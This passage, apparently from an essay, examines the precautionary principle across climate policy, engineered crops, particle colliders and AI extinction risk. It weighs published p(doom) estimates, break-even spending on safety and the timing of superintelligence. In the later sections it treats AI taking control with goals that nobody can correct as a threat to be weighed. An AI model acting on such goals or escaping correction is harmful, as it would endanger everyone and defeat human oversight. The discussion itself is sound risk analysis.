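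Whether Gardiner's principle applies then depends on which outcomes count as realistic. If nuclear war is a realistic result of cutting emissions, the worst case of acting is intolerable too, and the principle no longer applies. Dismissing nuclear war as unrealistic means judging it too improbable to count. A defender of maximin therefore needs a rough sense of which probabilities are negligible, though not exact probabilities.

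Steigleder and colleagues doubt that ambitious climate policy has an acceptable worst case, and their reasons are much better than Manson's. They attribute 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions to making materials such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia, and 27% to generating electricity. Ammonia is used to make the artificial fertiliser that helps feed much of the world. A badly planned transition could leave billions of poor people without the energy they need to develop. The government of a poor country cannot know how fast rich countries will cut emissions, so building up its economy with coal may even be the safest way to prepare for a hotter climate. The result would be catastrophic if every such country did this.

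These dangers belong in q, and some of them are much more likely than a nuclear war. But they vary from policy to policy. A sudden ban on fossil fuels in fertiliser production could cause famine, whereas replacing coal power where renewables are already cheaper has no comparable risk. Steigleder and colleagues show that q has to be estimated for each measure, much as "do something" had to be split into separate columns in Craven's grid. They conclude that climate ethics should give up the catastrophic version of the principle and weigh the risks on both sides.

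### Rules that forbid everything

Sunstein's main objection, developed in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, is that almost every option threatens some harm, so a strong precautionary principle forbids almost every option. This objection does not depend on infinities or far-fetched stories. Nuclear power risks an accident, so the principle forbids building reactors. But a country without reactors may burn more coal, which harms health and the climate, so the principle also forbids going without them. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. He did not reject precaution entirely, and later defended a narrower rule for catastrophes.

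The philosopher Daniel Steel answered in 2015 that precautions must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also prohibit it. If coal should be banned because a plausible mechanism links it to catastrophe, the same standard must apply to whatever replaces coal. If the evidence against both is equally good, that version of the principle gives no guidance, and a more demanding knowledge condition is needed. This repair works, but it requires considering the risks of the remedy, which the Wingspread wording leaves out.

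Turner and Hartzell tried to repair the Wingspread wording and found that each improvement caused a new problem. The statement doesn't specify who must take the precautions. If the duty falls on whoever contributes to the activity, it is unclear whether that includes shoppers who buy engineered food. The statement also sets no upper limit on precaution, since people can nearly always do more. Requiring the measures to be cost-effective would set a limit, but it would also bring back the economic analysis that many supporters wanted to escape.

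Turner and Hartzell's most important objection is that the less evidence a rule requires before it applies, the less people will know about what would prevent the harm. This objection also applied to Craven's original grid. Turner and Hartzell suspect that the precautionary principle is plausible only because it is vague. They allow that vagueness may suit a slogan for people who care about the environment and future generations, but it is a defect in a rule for making decisions.

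### Is the principle incoherent?

In 2006 Martin Peterson, a philosopher of risk, argued that even a very weak version of the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) sets out the proof. Peterson's version applies when two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes. If the chance of such an outcome is not negligible and is sufficiently higher under one option, people should prefer the other. He combined this with a trade-off condition, that if an option's non-fatal outcomes get worse, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly compensates. He also assumed that people can rank all their options consistently and that they never prefer an option to one that does at least as well in every possible state of the world.

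An example with numbers shows where the conflict lies.

| | Prosperity | Hardship | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Policy B | 30% | 62% | 8% |

Policy B offers a lower chance of prosperity than Policy A, but also a lower chance of disaster. Suppose that reducing the chance of disaster by two percentage points exactly compensates for the lower chance of prosperity, so that the policies are equally good. If a two-point difference is also enough to trigger the precautionary principle, people must strictly prefer B, which contradicts their being indifferent between the policies.

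Boyer-Kassem made three objections. One is that Peterson's framework requires a list of all possible outcomes, whereas some writers think the precautionary principle matters most for surprises, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Another is that the trade-off condition assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a higher risk of catastrophe, which a believer in precaution denies.

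Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To put numbers on his example, suppose one method kills the repair team in a single scenario with a probability of 15%, and the other kills them in five scenarios with a probability of about 10% each. Peterson's version favours the second method because 10% is less than 15%, but no sensible advocate of precaution would prefer it, since it kills the team about half the time.

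Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, rebuilt the proof to meet most of these objections. He considers only options with one catastrophic outcome each, which avoids the problem at the nuclear plant. He lets people leave some probabilities and values uncompared and drops the assumption of a complete ranking. His weaker trade-off condition requires only that, in at least one pair of options, choosing the one with the distinctly higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. This still contradicts the precautionary principle, which forbids that choice in every such pair. Stewart rejects the claim that the principle needs no list of outcomes, because he finds it implausible that it could guide anyone without some idea of what might happen.

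The stronger the proof becomes, the clearer it is that it comes down to one disagreement, over whether any benefit can ever justify a distinctly higher chance of catastrophe. It is consistent to hold that none can, but very few people live that way. Anyone who drives across the country to see a friend accepts a higher chance of dying for an ordinary pleasure.

Stewart suggests using both kinds of reasoning, one after the other. People first keep only the options that have the best expected value under at least one credible set of probabilities. From these, they choose the option that does best under the probabilities least favourable to it. Suppose that credible estimates of p run from 2% to 12%, with c, L and r at 2, 50 and 0.5, and that the remedy is safe. At 2%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1 and the precaution has one of 2.5. At 12%, the losses are 6 and 5. Each option is best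 under some estimate, so people keep both, then choose the precaution because its highest expected loss is 5, compared with 6 for doing nothing. They discard badges against global warming in the first step. If the highest credible estimate were 7%, they would discard the precaution in that step too.

Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and then compare expected values. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak prefers a single step that gives extra weight to worse outcomes but still considers the costs of precaution. If a 5% chance of catastrophe were weighted as if it were 10%, this rule would recommend the precaution above at a cost of 2% of income but not at 4%. Both Stewart's rule and Buchak's can recommend precaution where an ordinary expected-value calculation would not, but neither recommends it merely because catastrophe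 is possible.

### Four arguments side by side

The table compares Craven's original grid and the dismal theorem with two versions of the precautionary principle, the weak Rio rule and the strong Wingspread rule.

| | Does it need probabilities? | Must the stakes be unlimited? | Does it count the risks of the remedy? | What does it require? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craven's grid | No | No, but inaction must have the worse worst case | Only a global depression | Significant action now |
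| Dismal theorem | Yes, a whole distribution with a fat tail | Yes, the value of avoiding ruin must have no limit | No, it assumes a sure transfer to the future | No particular policy |
| Weak principle (Rio) | No figures, but a threat of serious or irreversible damage | No | Only through the word "cost-effective" | That states stop citing uncertainty as a reason for delay |
| Strong principle (Wingspread) | No figures, but a threat of harm | No | No | Precautionary measures, with no upper limit |

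## The same argument applied to engineered crops, particle colliders and artificial intelligence

Weitzman thought his theorem might also apply to dangers other than climate change. In his 2009 paper he listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, "runaway computer systems" and strangelets, which are hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into more of themselves. To rank these dangers, he asked how far prior knowledge and data limit the tail of each.

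Data on orbits and past collisions constrain estimates of the risk from asteroids. An impact of a size that occurs once in 100 million years has about a 2-in-a-million chance of happening in the next two centuries. Weitzman's 1% chance of more than 20°C of warming is 5,000 times larger. But this ranking depends on a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme warming falls off slowly. With the IPCC's 2021 range and Weitzman's extra feedback, such warming is still about 1,500 times likelier than the asteroid impact under a power law, but it is less likely than the impact under a normal curve.

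For engineered crops, Weitzman argued from theory that natural selection has tested countless combinations of genes over millions of years and only the fittest have survived, so a plant altered to suit farmers is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. He concluded that disasters from crops or asteroids were "extremely unlikely" and a climate disaster "only" very unlikely, though he admitted that this might be little more than raw intuition.

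### Repeated risks of ruin

The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors reached the opposite verdict on engineered crops in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). They argue that small risks of ruin add up. A society that accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying itself because the chance is so small has the same reason to accept the next one. After n such risks, each with probability p, the probability of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% after 1,000 risks, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, as in Pascal's table, and conclude that no benefit can outweigh it.

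Taleb and colleagues apply this rule only to harm that can spread across the whole world. A nuclear accident does most of its damage locally, so they leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis. They apply the rule to engineered crops because the genes can spread into wild plants and farmers grow the same few varieties over vast areas. They accept that evolution weeds out harmful mutations, but argue that it does so because each mutation starts in one place and fails there. A seed company can spread a new gene across a continent before anyone notices a problem.

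The argument that small risks add up is a good answer to Weitzman, but it requires each new crop to carry a separate risk. If there is instead a single 1-in-10,000 chance that genetic engineering as such is ruinous, the total risk stays at 1 in 10,000 however many crops farmers plant, and each harmless harvest is weak evidence that the true figure is lower. Taleb and colleagues also treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. Deciding which risks belong in that group requires a judgement about probability, which their rule was supposed to avoid.

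"The Precautionary Principle", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, compares growing engineered crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. It attributes hunger mainly to bad economic and agricultural policies. But if ruin has infinite cost, the possibility of a crop disease that only an engineered variety could resist is an equally strong argument for engineered crops. The paper's reply is that removing a source of danger is usually safer than adding a new technology to counter it. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has exceptions.

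### How safe must a collider be?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create strangelets that would consume the Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think it could not. One team added that if collisions like the collider's were dangerous, more stars would have exploded than astronomers observe. The team put the risk over ten years of operation below 2 in 100 million and called this bound safe.

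Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that the bound alone could not justify the experiment, because no government would approve one certain to kill 120 bystanders. British rules on radioactive waste aimed to keep the annual risk of an accident killing about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone alive requires a risk well below 10^−15 a year, or 10^−22 if future generations count too. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have accepted a 3-in-a-million chance that the first test would destroy the world.

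The figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. He also partly accepts the objection that he ignores benefits. The chance that a collider leads to a discovery that saves many lives is small, but it may not be small compared with 10^−15, so at such tiny probabilities a good estimate of the danger does not settle whether to run the experiment.

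### Is the fear of AI a Pascal's mugging?

Artificial intelligence should be a serious worry by Weitzman's test, because nobody has data on machines far more capable than people and no accepted theory limits what they might do. Critics often dismiss the fear that such machines could cause human extinction as a Pascal's wager, or as a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast but finite stake determines the decision. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses research on existential risk to rob one of Pascal's descendants in the same way.

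The usual reply is that the probability is not tiny. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. Most published estimates for AI are far higher. The estimates below come from two economics papers, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and Growiec and Prettner (2026), *The Economics of p(doom)*. The second paper takes individuals' estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development.

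| Who | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | about 3% by 2100 |
| More than 2,500 AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
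| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | above 95% |

The entries cover different periods, and some people include outcomes short of extinction.

A high probability of catastrophe does not fully answer the charge that work on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues that the probability of making a difference is what matters. If one researcher's career lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it saves about eight lives in expectation but will almost certainly save nobody. A commenter replies that the debate is often about what the world should do. A government programme that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% has a 1-in-100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is far too high for a Pascal's mugging.

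In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan suggest ignoring a tiny chance of a great reward when many symmetric possibilities exist. Pascal can therefore ignore a stranger who promises him a great reward for his wallet, since some other stranger might reward him for keeping it. This reply works less well against the fear of AI if there is specific evidence that some ways of building it are more dangerous than others.

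### Numbers without a track record

A more serious objection is that the estimates have no sound basis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past fires and astronomers can calculate orbits, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable past events nor an established theory. A good record of predicting elections does not help much either, because it cannot show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

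Growiec and Prettner's own formula shows how soft the numbers are. They break the risk into the probabilities that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes control (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), and that, if its goals start out well, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). The total is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The total is 19% if each probability is 50%, but 0.19% if each is 10%. There is little evidence to rule out either set of guesses.

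Measurements constrain climate sensitivity, but there is no measured physical distribution for AI, so nobody can say whether the distribution of its possible harms has a fat or thin tail. In both cases, waiting for decisive evidence may mean waiting until the damage is irreversible.

This likeness supports one answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, that an unreliable estimate is no reason to treat the risk as zero, though it is no reason to treat it as 10% either. Growiec and Prettner offer a better answer by calculating how much risk would be acceptable instead of predicting how much there is. If the acceptable level were far above or far below every credible estimate, the disagreement over estimates would not matter. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including very low ones.

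### How much risk is faster growth worth?

A policy to cut emissions typically costs a few per cent of income. Forgoing advanced AI might mean giving up enormous growth, so the cost of precaution in the break-even test could be vast too. In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposed that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Houlden (2024) extended the model and found that the case for taking large risks is weaker if the economy would also grow without AI.

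The answer depends heavily on relative risk aversion, η. When η is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. When η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling. People who are already comfortable would then gain little from becoming a thousand times richer, but would still lose a lot from extinction.

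Growiec and Prettner suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year unless it kills everyone at once, and they discount the future at 3% a year. The second column below gives the highest extinction risk they find acceptable.

| Relative risk aversion (η) | Published limit | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if that value is 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 65% |
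| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 10% |

At η = 1.5, which they consider realistic, even the superforecasters' 0.38% risk is too high. But the published limits fall steeply partly because the value of life rises with η. The limits fit a model in which life would still be worth living on 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year for an average American. At η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth 430 years of consumption. By comparison, American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. For someone with around 40 years left, that is 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life.

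The last column repeats the calculation with that lower value. Greater risk aversion still reduces the acceptable risk, but from 65% to 10% instead of from 45% to almost nothing. These limits fall within the range of expert estimates, so the choice depends on which expert is right. The result also depends on the discount rate. At 3% a year, the welfare of people living a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as that of people alive today. A lower rate would give more weight to lasting prosperity and to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

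### Spending on safety

Precaution against AI can also mean funding safety research while development continues, which preserves AI's possible benefits. Here the break-even test requires only the cost of the research and the share of the risk that research removes.

Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With η = 2, a life worth $10 million and no weight on future generations, he calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%.

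These results are hard to reconcile with his assumptions. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and spending all of it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes life ten times as valuable as intended. With both in the same units, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. For risks below about 2.4%, the best amount is zero, because spending would reduce the risk too little to be worth the money.

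The case for large spending therefore holds at the median estimates that AI researchers gave, but not at the cautious 1% that Jones used. It would also hold at 1% if safety research were much more effective than he assumes. That is quite possible, since the first few billion dollars may achieve far more than the last.

Growiec and Prettner report even larger sums. With η = 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure is the value of complete safety to them and, like the price in Weitzman's theorem, does not show how much any actual programme could achieve. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks than governments now undertake. They prefer this analysis to arguments from the vast number of future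 people, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### The cost of waiting

The many-gods objection applies to precautionary arguments for halting or delaying AI, because delay could also be deadly. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-behaved superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. It might also protect humanity from engineered pandemics and other dangers.

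Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, since researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, waiting longer leads to more deaths than it prevents. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

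His model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes everyone has a 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, but the actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If launching now carries a 20% risk, a year's wait is worthwhile in his model only if it reduces the risk to about 18%. At the actual death rate, a reduction to 19.4% is enough.

Bostrom also counts only people who already exist. Extinction would prevent all future generations, and he notes that counting them can justify very long delays. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct view. Still, governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so his calculation is closer to ordinary politics than one that gives those people most of the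 weight.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares called in 2025 for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom's model supports their position in one extreme case, where never launching advanced AI is the best choice because the initial risk is very high and safety research makes almost no progress. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how dangerous the technology is and whether research can make it safer. A milder proposal would set successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and let companies pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards.

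Both proposals need other developers to comply. Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a careless rival would run a 15% risk. The overall risk is 7%. If the careful company pauses alone, it might cut its own risk to 2% but see its chance of finishing first fall to 50%, which raises the overall risk to 8.5%. If both companies pause, their chances of finishing first might stay the same while their risks fall to 2% and 10%, which lowers the overall risk to 3.6%.
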